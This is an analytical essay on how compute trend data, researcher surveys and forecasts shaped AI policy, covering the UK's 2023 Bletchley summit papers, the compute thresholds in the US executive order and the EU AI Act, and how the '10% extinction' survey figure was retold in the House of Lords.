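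Narayanan and Kapoor thought most people used these figures merely to signal that some experts consider the risk significant. They doubted that numbers were good even for that, because listeners interpret them so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put her estimate of AI doom at 15% and described herself as an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would have reserved that word for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times smaller. They strongly disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which gave no probability, but they preferred its bluntness.

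## How the UK government's 2023 summit papers used each kind of evidence

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government published two papers on what it called "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The main one, *Frontier AI*, is a discussion paper to support the summit. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote its companion, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The two papers draw on trend data from Epoch, surveys of researchers and forecasts from Metaculus, but they treat some of this evidence as far more reliable than the rest.

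The officials wrote that the discussion paper "focuses on evidence for risks" and that they discussed those risks "in order to galvanize action to mitigate them". Its evidence is therefore likely to lean towards concern, although the paper also mentions sceptics often.

| Evidence | Discussion paper | Annex A |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Up 55 million times in a decade | "A clear trend" of growth, with no rate |
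| Algorithms | Roughly halve compute needs each year | No rate |
| Training data | Growing by over 50% a year | Demand for high-quality text may exceed supply by 2026 |
| Surveys | Over 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035, with a note on criticism | 50% chance by 2040–2068, with a warning about samples and design |
| Prediction platforms | None in the text | Expect general AI "much sooner", with no date |
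| Extinction or loss of control | Opposing views, in words | A judgement in words |

### Trends as settled facts

In the discussion paper, the UK government states the growth in compute and training data without a range or hedge, and doesn't mention that many of the underlying values are estimates. The sentence on algorithms is only slightly more cautious, since it begins "Research suggests".

The notes behind all these figures cite Epoch. The paper also credits Epoch for two charts, one listing recent AI achievements and the other showing the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. It credits a third, which plots test scores against compute, to David Owen, whom Epoch hired as a senior researcher in 2023. Readers at the summit got the quantitative case that AI was advancing quickly largely from Epoch, a small organisation.

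The claim about algorithms covers "vision and language models", but the two published studies cited in its note measured only image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown found that compute needs halved every 16 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu found that they halved every nine, so "each year" is a fair middle value. The paper leaves out Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 4 to 25 months. For language models, the note cites "a forthcoming analysis by Epoch", which outsiders could not yet check. When that analysis came out in March 2024, its estimate of about eight months supported the government's claim.

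Other notes contain small mistakes. One cites Epoch's 2022 paper on compute trends for the growth rates of spending, hardware costs and algorithms, but that paper measured training compute. Ben Cottier covered spending in a separate Epoch report. A note on the GPT chart explains floating-point operations per second, although the chart shows total training compute. The PDF of the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) includes the web links behind the notes, and several lead to summaries on Epoch's website. The officials may have relied more on these summaries than on the papers.

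The paper then used these trends to forecast further progress. It argued that a limit on compute, algorithms, hardware or improvements after training was unlikely to stop progress, because progress had come from all four. This assumes that the four drivers are fairly independent. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues make that doubtful, since the largest gains from algorithms seemed to appear only at large scale. The forecast also becomes firmer as the paper goes on. In a heading midway through, rapid progress is "likely to continue for several years", but in the conclusion the trends behind it "will continue".

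In Annex A, the UK government is more cautious about the same evidence. It accepts that the link between compute and performance gives "some basis" for prediction, but adds that new abilities may appear unexpectedly as models grow. It also lists what could make the current approach falter, including shortages of chips and good data.

The two papers seem to disagree about when data will run short, though both cite the same study, Epoch's *Will we run out of data?* Annex A gives 2026 as the year when demand for high-quality text may exceed supply. The discussion paper says that developers will probably need data beyond what is readily available online to keep up the pace "past 2030". Epoch had estimated separate dates for high-quality and lower-quality text, and 2030 was the earliest date for lower-quality text.

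### Where the 55 million came from

A 55-million-fold increase is about 25.7 doublings. Over ten years, that would mean compute doubled every 4.7 months. The discussion paper cites a study by Sevilla and colleagues, which is known for a doubling time of about six months. That rate gives 20 doublings in ten years, or about a million-fold increase. The government's figure is more than 50 times larger.

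Comparing two individual models can produce a gap of this size. Suppose the fitted trend rises a millionfold in a decade. If the first model used a fifth of the compute the trend line gives for its date, and the last used ten times what the line gives, the last model used 50 million times as much compute as the first. The fitted trend uses every system in the dataset, so unusual models at either end affect it much less. A writer who compares an early model with the latest record-holder may therefore report much faster growth than the trend, even if the arithmetic is correct.

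*Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) suggests a simpler explanation. In August 2022 the government was collecting evidence on the country's future computing needs, and this was the response from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research group in Oxford. Heim and Anderljung wrote that compute for notable systems was doubling every six months and had grown "by a factor of 55 million over the last 12 years". They cited the same study by Sevilla and colleagues, which Heim had co-written.

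Growth of 55-million-fold over twelve years means a doubling time of 5.6 months, almost exactly the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for regular-scale systems between 2010 and 2022. The 55-million figure therefore seems to describe a twelve-year trend that someone later attributed to "the past decade". It can't have come from a comparison with GPT-4, because OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after Heim and Anderljung wrote.

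The discussion paper's notes support this reading. According to one of them, spending on compute tripled each year while the cost of compute fell by about 30%. A pound would then buy 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much compute each year, so total compute would multiply by 3 × 1.43, or about 4.3, each year. At that rate, it would multiply by about 2 million in ten years and 38 million in twelve.

Growth of 55 million times in a decade is nearly sixfold a year. At that rate, compute would grow about 7,400 times in the next five years, compared with about 1,000 times at fourfold annual growth.

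An annual rate is easier to check and makes such slips less likely. Yoshua Bengio, who was on the discussion paper's review panel, later chaired the International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026. The 2026 report presents Epoch's data more carefully, using an annual rate and hedging its statement about the largest runs.

### The $150 billion training run

A UK government note projected the cost of a single training run to show that growth could not continue indefinitely. It started from a reported $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, assumed that spending would triple every year, and arrived at $150 billion after seven years. But tripling $50 million seven times gives about $109 billion.

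The officials may have used an unrounded growth rate, since 3.14 times a year would give $150 billion. At the pace they assumed, the discrepancy is less than four months of growth. The starting cost makes a bigger difference. Another note in the same paper reports a claim by OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. That figure may include more than the compute for the final run, but starting from $100 million would give about $219 billion.

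In the main text, this became a statement that sustaining the trend past 2030 would mean spending "hundreds of billions of pounds" on one run. At about $1.2 to the pound, $109 billion is roughly £90 billion, so the text overstates the corrected figure for 2030. One more year of tripling would take it to about £270 billion, so the mistake does not undermine the argument that developers could not keep up this pace for long without a new approach.

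### Surveys with a warning attached

The discussion paper is more cautious about surveys. It reports that the median researcher in some surveys thought machines were more than 10% likely to reach human level by 2035, but adds that the surveys "have been critiqued". A note lists the 2016 ESPAI, the 2019 survey by Zhang and others, and the 2022 ESPAI, and gives the 2022 survey's response rate as 17%. It says that the organisers of the two earlier surveys looked for response bias and found no significant evidence of it, but that unmeasured differences could still matter.

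This is a fair summary, but the note's figures for Zhang's survey are confusing. It gives 296 respondents and a response rate of 20%, yet 296 is only 11% of the 2,652 people invited. The 20% matches the 524 who took part, so the 296 were probably those who answered the relevant question.

The wording of the question affected the forecast, which is a more serious problem than the response rate, but the note doesn't mention it. In the 2022 ESPAI, the forecast reached 10% in 2029 when the question was about tasks, but only in 2050 when it was about occupations, so the government could not have written the same sentence if it had relied on the question about occupations.

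The papers also use different statistics. The discussion paper gives a 10% chance by 2035, while Annex A reports that surveys from 2011 to 2022 put a 50% chance somewhere between 2040 and 2068. These estimates are compatible, but the first would probably make the matter seem more urgent to ministers.

Similarly, the discussion paper presents researchers as two camps, although the surveys show that many of them are very uncertain about timing. After the survey result, it says that "many, if not most, other researchers" do not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years. But a researcher who sees a 15% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060 belongs in both groups.

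One of the two sources for the sceptical sentence is the NLP Community Metasurvey. About 5% of that survey's target population took part, a much lower share than in the ESPAI, but the paper mentions a low response rate only for the ESPAI.

### Forecasting as "a limited tool"

In Annex A, the UK government makes the same general criticisms of forecasts and surveys. It calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that depends on assumptions, can draw on too narrow a range of expertise, and often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. It says a forecast may leave out factors such as regulation, public acceptance and what people might achieve by combining several AI systems.

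The forecasts it cites include a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, whose title puts the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 below 1%. It also cites surveys that put the chance at 50% as early as 2040. This gap gave the office good reason to be wary of exact figures.

Annex A cites a 2023 blog post by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on the weaknesses of surveys, and the PDF of the discussion paper links to the same post at the word "critiqued". The post's title is a question about whether half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% chance that AI will kill us all, so it was aimed at the extinction figure. Both teams of officials cited it when they discussed dates, though who answers a survey affects both kinds of estimate.

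Annex A uses Metaculus in a single clause, which follows the survey dates and says that some prediction platforms and surveys of the public put AGI "much sooner". The source for the platforms is Metaculus's "weakly general" question, but Annex A gives neither the forecast date nor the question's definition. Its own glossary defines AGI as human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks, while a system could meet the Metaculus definition by passing four particular tests. Part of the gap between the platforms' forecasts and the survey dates therefore comes from different definitions. Metaculus's more demanding question on general AI would have been a better comparison.

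The Government Office for Science relied more on conversations, consulting over 50 experts between April and September 2023. Their dates for a first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. It noted that the sample was not representative and warned that many people who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in saying so. Neither paper applied that warning to the groups behind the trends and surveys.

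Annex A describes five scenarios for 2030 instead of giving a forecast. In one, AI agents from the open-source community surprise the world, and in another, AI disappoints investors and many businesses never make good use of it. The office gave none of the scenarios a probability, and it deliberately left out any that were largely benign because it wanted policy-makers to test their plans against difficult conditions. This is a sensible way to prepare for uncertainty, but readers can't use the scenarios to judge which future is likely.

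### Extinction without a number

Neither paper's text gives a numerical probability of human extinction from AI. The discussion paper reports that many experts think loss of control is very unlikely, while many others think it is a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic. The paper's conclusion that the risks require more research "regardless of likelihood" does not depend on which group is right.

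Annex A comes closer to a judgement on existential risk, which it defines as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. It says there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future frontier AI, but that "many experts see this as highly unlikely".

Annex A also prints the British intelligence community's probability yardstick, which assigns probability ranges to phrases. "Remote chance" means 0–5%, and "highly unlikely" means 10–20%. If the yardstick applies to the sentence about existential risk, that sentence means many experts put the risk at 10–20%. That is higher than the ESPAI's median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, and much higher than the 3% and 0.38% that the two groups in the persuasion tournament gave for extinction by 2100.

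The officials almost certainly didn't mean this. Later in Annex A they describe the same view as "very low likelihood", which is not a term on the yardstick. But elsewhere they seem to use yardstick terms as intended. For example, they call it "almost certain" that frontier models will become more capable if developers keep their access to data, chips, money and skills. Readers can't tell which sentences follow the scale. Leaving out a number did not prevent a misleading impression of precision, because the yardstick attaches numbers to its terms.

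The officials probably knew about the survey figures for extinction risk. Both papers cite the 2022 ESPAI, which reported them, and Mitchell's post, which has the 10% figure in its title. The officials may have left the figures out because they distrusted them, or because a government paper that included them would have dominated the news, but neither paper gives a reason.

The summit papers' verbal summary of expert opinion is harder to check than the ESPAI survey, which has a known sample, a fixed question and a published spread of answers. "Many experts" could mean ten people or most of the field, and Annex A's main discussion of existential risk gives no source for the claim that many consider it very unlikely. But the verbal summary makes clear that experts disagree, which a median of 5% would have hidden.

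### How the figures reached officials

Heim and Anderljung's submission gave the British government Epoch's data nearly four months before ChatGPT came out. Their reasoning resembles that of the later discussion paper. They attributed the growth in compute largely to higher spending, noting that the fastest supercomputer had improved only 245-fold while the compute used for AI grew about 50-million-fold. They did not expect the trend to last indefinitely, because the cost would soon become too high.

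Heim and Anderljung argued that compute is a useful proxy for what a model can do, and therefore for the harm it might cause. They wanted any government fund that gave researchers computing time to review larger allocations more strictly. More generally, they expected compute to become an important factor in deciding how heavily to regulate a system.

The same figure of 55 million appears in this submission, but the officials could have found it in something else by Heim or Epoch. The match suggests that policy documents had repeated the number for so long that they had stopped giving its original time span.

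In 2023 the contact became more direct, through the consultations with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that Epoch AI lists in its impact report. The government's discussion paper offers some confirmation, because its notes cite two Epoch studies that were still forthcoming. One was the analysis of language models, and the other was a study with Open Philanthropy and the University of California, Berkeley, on improving models cheaply after training. Whoever wrote the notes must have seen drafts or spoken to someone who knew the results.

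Eight outside experts reviewed the discussion paper. They included Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, who argued nine months later that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction. The paper says that the panel provided comments but not what they were, so it is unclear whether Narayanan influenced the decision to leave out the number. Either none of the eight caught the mistake about the decade, or someone did and the officials did not correct it.

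Annex A lists a different set of contributors. Seven worked at Google DeepMind and others at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and British universities, but nobody is listed from Epoch. This difference may partly explain why the discussion paper is full of growth rates while Annex A has hardly any. Another likely reason is that the Government Office for Science based its method on workshops and scenarios, which depend less on such figures.

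### What the papers show about decisions

Neither paper records a decision that depended on any of these numbers. The government wrote both for a summit it had already called, so they can't have prompted it, and it stated in each that the contents were not government policy. The discussion paper mainly recommended more research into AI risk, and the subtitle of its PDF edition describes it as a paper "on the need for further research".

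The officials' argument would have been the same if they had written one million instead of 55 million, because a millionfold increase in a decade is also extraordinary. The government updated the web version in April 2025 but left the figure at 55 million. If an official had needed the number to set a budget or a legal limit, someone would probably have compared it with Epoch's published doubling time and noticed the discrepancy.

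This looks like a mixture of conceptual and symbolic use. The paper used the trends to explain simply why AI was improving, in terms of compute, data and algorithms, and that explanation could have changed how a minister thought about the subject. Officials had also set out to make a case for research, and the trends made that case appear to rest on measurement. The texts alone can't show which effect was stronger.

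Annex A lists "requiring reporting of training of large-scale models" among the possible ways to reduce future risks. That measure would need a compute threshold, but Annex A doesn't say how much compute makes a model large-scale. An order President Biden signed five days later set a figure.

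## Compute thresholds in the US executive order and the EU AI Act

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, and the EU AI Act, which negotiators agreed on less than six weeks later, both made training compute a legal test. Companies above a compute threshold have obligations to the government that companies below it do not, whereas the growth rates in the British summit papers committed nobody to anything. If compute data changed a decision in 2023, it was most likely a decision about one of these thresholds.

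### What the two laws required

The US order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". These companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Commerce was to define which models counted and keep the definition up to date. Until it did, the order's own thresholds applied.

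Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, 2025). The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

| Law | Training compute above | Models | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order | 10^26 operations | Any | Report training plans, security measures and test results |
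| US order | 10^23 operations | Those trained mainly on biological sequence data | The same |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose | Notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the EU set a lower threshold than the US and attached more extensive duties to it. The US order mostly required reporting information to the government.

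The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. At a more realistic 30% to 40% of full speed, it would need four to six weeks. People often confused total operations with operations per second. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a reprint of a 2024 Associated Press story, described the reporting threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a million times the speed of the clusters in the order.

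### Where 10^26 came from

The order gives no reason for 10^26, but the number had already appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper led by Markus Anderljung. The paper suggested that one simple approach would be to treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. Anderljung was also one of the two researchers who had sent Epoch's compute figures to the British government the year before.

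On 19 September, 41 days before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott proposed the same number to a US Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Alstott was a senior information scientist at RAND and had worked on technology policy in the White House. He suggested that developers should have to protect models from theft if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. He called such models "several times larger than any AI system made before".

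RAND also helped to write the order. The most detailed account is a critical letter to RAND from Senator Ted Cruz, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz describes the order as a plan to control speech, but he takes the drafting details from a December 2023 Politico report. According to that report, RAND's senior information scientist and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4, which contains the thresholds. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions.

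Cruz also exaggerates in claiming that the order adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted mandatory security procedures and independent assessments that could delay a model's release, whereas the order called for reports from developers. He suggested covering clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, but the order's limit of 10^20 operations a second corresponds to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, at peak speed in the usual number format. The drafters changed much of what Alstott proposed but kept his threshold of 10^26 operations.

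All this makes it likely that the number reached the order through RAND, but it doesn't explain why anyone picked 10^26. Alstott's only stated reason was that it was several times larger than any existing system, which required some idea of how much compute the largest system had used. Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 would fit well, since 10^26 is five times as much. But Alstott cited no dataset, and RAND also had access to the second-hand reports behind Epoch's estimate. The government could also have asked OpenAI. In September 2023, Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* named OpenAI alongside RAND as an advocate of making cloud companies identify their customers.

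The origin of the biological threshold, 10^23 operations, is even less clear. Alstott's testimony mentions biosecurity as a particular area of concern but doesn't mention this figure, and the order doesn't explain it.

### Where 10^25 came from

The European threshold was added late in the negotiations. *EU reaches deal on AI Act* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the tiered rules for foundation models among the "genuinely new items" of the final stages. The day before the deal, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a Euractiv report on a compromise document under which any model above 10^25 FLOP automatically counted as systemic. An annex gave other criteria for designating models, including the number of business users.

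At a press conference after the deal, the Commission said that it had chosen the threshold to include important generative models. But Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reported that there had been no discussion of whether existing models met it, and that the Commission expected companies to assess this themselves. These statements are hard to reconcile, because choosing a threshold that includes important models requires a rough idea of their compute. Officials may have wanted to avoid naming companies, since they also stressed that they had not written the rules with particular companies in mind.

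The European Commission says in a later question-and-answer page that the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones so far. That explains why the EU set its threshold near the frontier and the US set its own above it, but not why the EU chose 10^25 rather than, say, 5 × 10^24.

Epoch could have influenced this decision through its consultations with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. But Epoch's impact report doesn't say that they discussed the threshold, and the Parliament and the member states also had to agree to the number. The consultations could instead have been about the centre's work on classifying models, which continued long after the deal. According to a copy of the Commission's answers on IEU Monitoring (2024), the centre was still researching what should count as a general-purpose model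 in November 2024.

### What the compute data contributed

Compute researchers helped make a threshold a conceivable policy. Heim and Anderljung had raised the idea of regulating by compute with the British government in 2022, and Epoch's trend data supported their case by showing how closely recent progress had followed growth in compute.

A legislator can write a compute threshold without any public dataset, because developers count FLOP for their own purposes. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that they plan the compute for a training run carefully, for both technical and financial reasons. The AI Act relies on the same fact. In a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act explains that training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so developers should know in advance that they will exceed the threshold.

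The public record does not show that Epoch's data, or anyone else's, set the level of either threshold. Both are powers of ten, and choosing them required little precision. Anyone who knew that the largest model had used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP could have set one threshold just below that model's compute and the other just above it. An estimate for GPT-4 twice as high as Epoch's would have supported the same two thresholds.

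There is much better evidence that the data helped people apply the thresholds afterwards. The European Commission cites Epoch for its estimate that training a model at the EU threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Epoch also worked out which biological models the US order affected, and researchers have used its database to forecast how many models will cross each threshold.

### Which models stood above the lines

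A regulator with a list of models and their training compute can see who different thresholds would affect. Epoch's current estimates for three well-known models show how the two general thresholds separated models at the end of 2023.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | No | No |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
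| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The general US threshold covered no existing model, since even Gemini Ultra, the largest model of the year, fell below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the total training compute of the notable models that Epoch recorded for 2023 at 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. A single model would have needed about three-quarters of that total to reach the US threshold.

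A regulator could use Epoch's list to choose a threshold but not to enforce one. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4's training compute includes both thresholds, so the estimate couldn't prove whether the model was above or below either one. The order and the Act therefore rely on developers to calculate training compute, since they know their own figures.

In response to the order, Epoch AI studied its effect on models trained on biological data and found that one protein language model exceeded the threshold of 10^23 operations. The order covers models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", and Epoch found it unclear how this applies to a general model later fine-tuned on biology, or to one trained on a mixture of data. The threshold is about a third of GPT-3's training compute, so this ambiguity could affect many models. Nothing public shows whether the White House had a similar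 list of models when it chose the threshold.

### How many models will cross the lines

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training compute grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number. It estimates the compute of the largest training run in each future year from hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the compute of other models, relative to the largest, will follow roughly the distribution seen since 2010, draws random samples from that distribution, and counts how many exceed the threshold.

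The median scenario continues past trends, with the compute used in the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models growing 18% a year. In this scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Disappointing progress limits that cost to $30 billion in the conservative scenario, and it reaches about $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning start from the total compute used for AI worldwide, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with weights they describe as subjective. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this share among models of different sizes the way developers did between 2017 and 2023.

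| Projection | Threshold | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 (scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 (scenarios) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 (90% interval) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 (90% interval) |

In April 2025, by comparison, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26.

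The two projections agree fairly well. Epoch's median roughly doubles each year after 2027, which implies about 120 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, inside Kumar and Manning's interval. This agreement is weaker support than it would be if the projections were independent, because both rely on Epoch's database of notable models, which misses many smaller models. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 met its criteria for notability.

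The number of models above a threshold also differs from the number a regulator must deal with. Kumar and Manning point out that EU law wouldn't apply to a model available only in China, and might not apply to one already on the market when the duties began in August 2025. But companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own, and neither projection counts them.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

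Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the non-profit research division of the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in a July 2024 paper. She saw "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk and, as KSL quotes her, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites her group's work for two of the objections to compute thresholds, that better data, optimisation and new model designs can make a model more capable without more compute, and that it is unclear how to count FLOP for some kinds of system.

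Algorithmic progress makes the first of these problems worse every year. Even at the low end of published estimates of that progress, a capability that required 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order would require less than the EU threshold within three years. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face raised a different objection in the same news story, that a widely used product can do a lot of harm without being large.

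The main defence of thresholds is that they are only a first filter. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes them as a way to narrow down which models regulators look at, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), which Heim co-wrote, takes a similar view. Heim and Leonie Koessler examined in 2024 where to set such a threshold. According to the summary in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a threshold above the frontier covers models with new abilities that are hard to predict, and one at the frontier covers models that may already be dangerous. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious choice but may burden developers unnecessarily.

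Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of Hooker's case. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", because a model's capabilities are themselves an imperfect proxy and compute is one step further removed. But compute is easy to measure, and a developer knows the figure before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists.

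Both sides agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they disagree about how often a dangerous model will fall below the threshold. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, whereas nobody examines a dangerous model below it. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's bill, defended the 10^26 threshold by saying that it exempted existing models that testers had already found unable to cause critical harm. That addresses the objection that thresholds catch too many models, but not Hooker's concern that they miss dangerous ones.

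The objection that compute is a poor measure of risk matters less when a law allows exceptions to its threshold. Under the AI Act, the EU can designate a dangerous model that used little compute, and a developer can argue that a large model is harmless. The US order had no such procedure for individual models, though the Commerce Department could change the technical conditions. Its drafters evidently knew that equal compute doesn't mean equal risk, since they set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data a thousand times lower. Compute thresholds seem justified as a first filter as long as regulators can also examine models below them and the thresholds are kept up to date.

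The threshold is hard to keep current because there are good reasons to move it in both directions. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, and *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested a formula that would do so automatically as new models improved on standard tests. There is also a case for raising it as the number of models grows. Tying the threshold to the largest training run so far would keep the workload manageable. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run, with little change through 2028. But such a threshold could exempt a model that can still help someone build a biological weapon, just because another company has trained a bigger one.

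### What became of the thresholds

President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, within hours of taking office (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). The following month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the order's general threshold. By these estimates, no company released a model above that threshold while the order was in force, though companies may still have had to report on training runs that were planned or under way.

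In its last days, the Biden administration had also issued a rule on AI exports, the AI Diffusion Framework, which used 10^26 to define the "controlled models" subject to its requirements. The Trump administration withdrew that rule too.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 kept the 10^25 FLOP threshold and added a lower one, 10^23, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A draft had set the lower threshold at 10^22, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Specialised models, such as those for transcription or weather forecasting, don't count as general-purpose even if they exceed it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that a model with about a billion parameters would typically reach 10^23 FLOP if its developer trained it on substantial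 datasets. By the usual rule of thumb, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than 50 times as many as GPT-3 had, so few models that small would qualify.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will base its enforcement on them. So far the Commission's AI Office has mostly worked through technical discussions with companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects to continue these discussions after August 2026 and to use formal powers when they aren't enough.

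In the United States, the 10^26-operation threshold survived in state law. California's Senate Bill 1047 combined it with a training cost of at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which uses the same threshold to define a frontier model and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act also uses the figure. The only reason Alstott had given for 10^26 was that it was several times more compute than any existing system had used, and by then this was no longer true. The states seem to have taken the number from earlier legislation rather than from newer data on compute.

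## What was quoted in the press, parliaments and congressional hearings

Legislators can quote a survey without reading it, after coming across its results in a newspaper, podcast or briefing. Each retelling may change what the results mean. Transcripts of debates and hearings show some of these changes word by word. They also show how often people argued about the dangers of AI without citing any figure from AI Impacts, Epoch or Metaculus.

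### How the 10% figure changed

On 24 March 2023 the New York Times published an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against the harms of digital products. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had put the chance of a crash at 10%, and presented the 2022 AI Impacts survey result as the equivalent for AI. A version of the analogy appeared in the British House of Lords that summer, and another almost three years later.

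| Version | Who holds the view | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, question on control, 2022 | At least half of 162 respondents | 10% or more | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from human inability to control advanced AI |
| Harari, Harris and Raskin, March 2023 | Half of over 700 researchers | 10% or more | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from future AI systems |
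| Lord St John of Bletso, July 2023 | Half of leading AI researchers | 10% or more | Extinction, from inability to control AI |
| Lord Strasburger, January 2026 | A majority of AI researchers | 10% or more | An outcome as bad as extinction, from superintelligent AI |

The essay kept the words about disempowerment, which later speakers dropped. But it presented an answer from fewer than a quarter of the survey's respondents as if it came from all of them. It also described the cause as future AI systems in general, and the median answer to the question closest to that wording was 5%. The essay called the respondents top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, but AI Impacts had invited people who published at two conferences, wherever they worked.

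The plane comparison is also misleading because aircraft engineers can estimate the chance of a crash from tests, physics and the record of earlier planes. AI Impacts' respondents were guessing about machines that nobody had built, and many had given the subject little thought.

In a House of Lords debate on advanced AI on 24 July 2023, St John said he had listened the day before to "The AI Dilemma", a podcast by Harris and Raskin, and had found the 10% figure alarming. He correctly linked the figure to the survey's question about control, but he didn't name the survey or its organisers, so his colleagues could not easily have looked it up.

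St John quoted the number and said it had startled him, but he kept his opinion. He saw no existential threat as long as developers concentrated on narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and he pointed out that nobody had yet achieved general AI. This doesn't really answer the respondents, since their question was about future systems.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who did fear extinction, used the plane analogy without mentioning the survey result it was first used to illustrate. He asked whether his colleagues would board a plane if its engineers put the chance of a crash at 5%, and called this a "well-known question". His version left out the half of the engineers who disagreed. The 5% matches the survey's median for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but he gave no source and may have picked the figure because it is small and still frightening.

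### The "majority" of 2026

In a short House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (House of Lords, 2026). *A pause on superintelligent AI*, by the commentator lovkush, quotes from the speeches, including Strasburger's statement that a majority of researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

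His wording is closest to the survey's five-outcome question, on which 48% of respondents, just short of a majority, gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. If he meant the question about control, he could have said "at least half". Neither question mentioned superintelligence.

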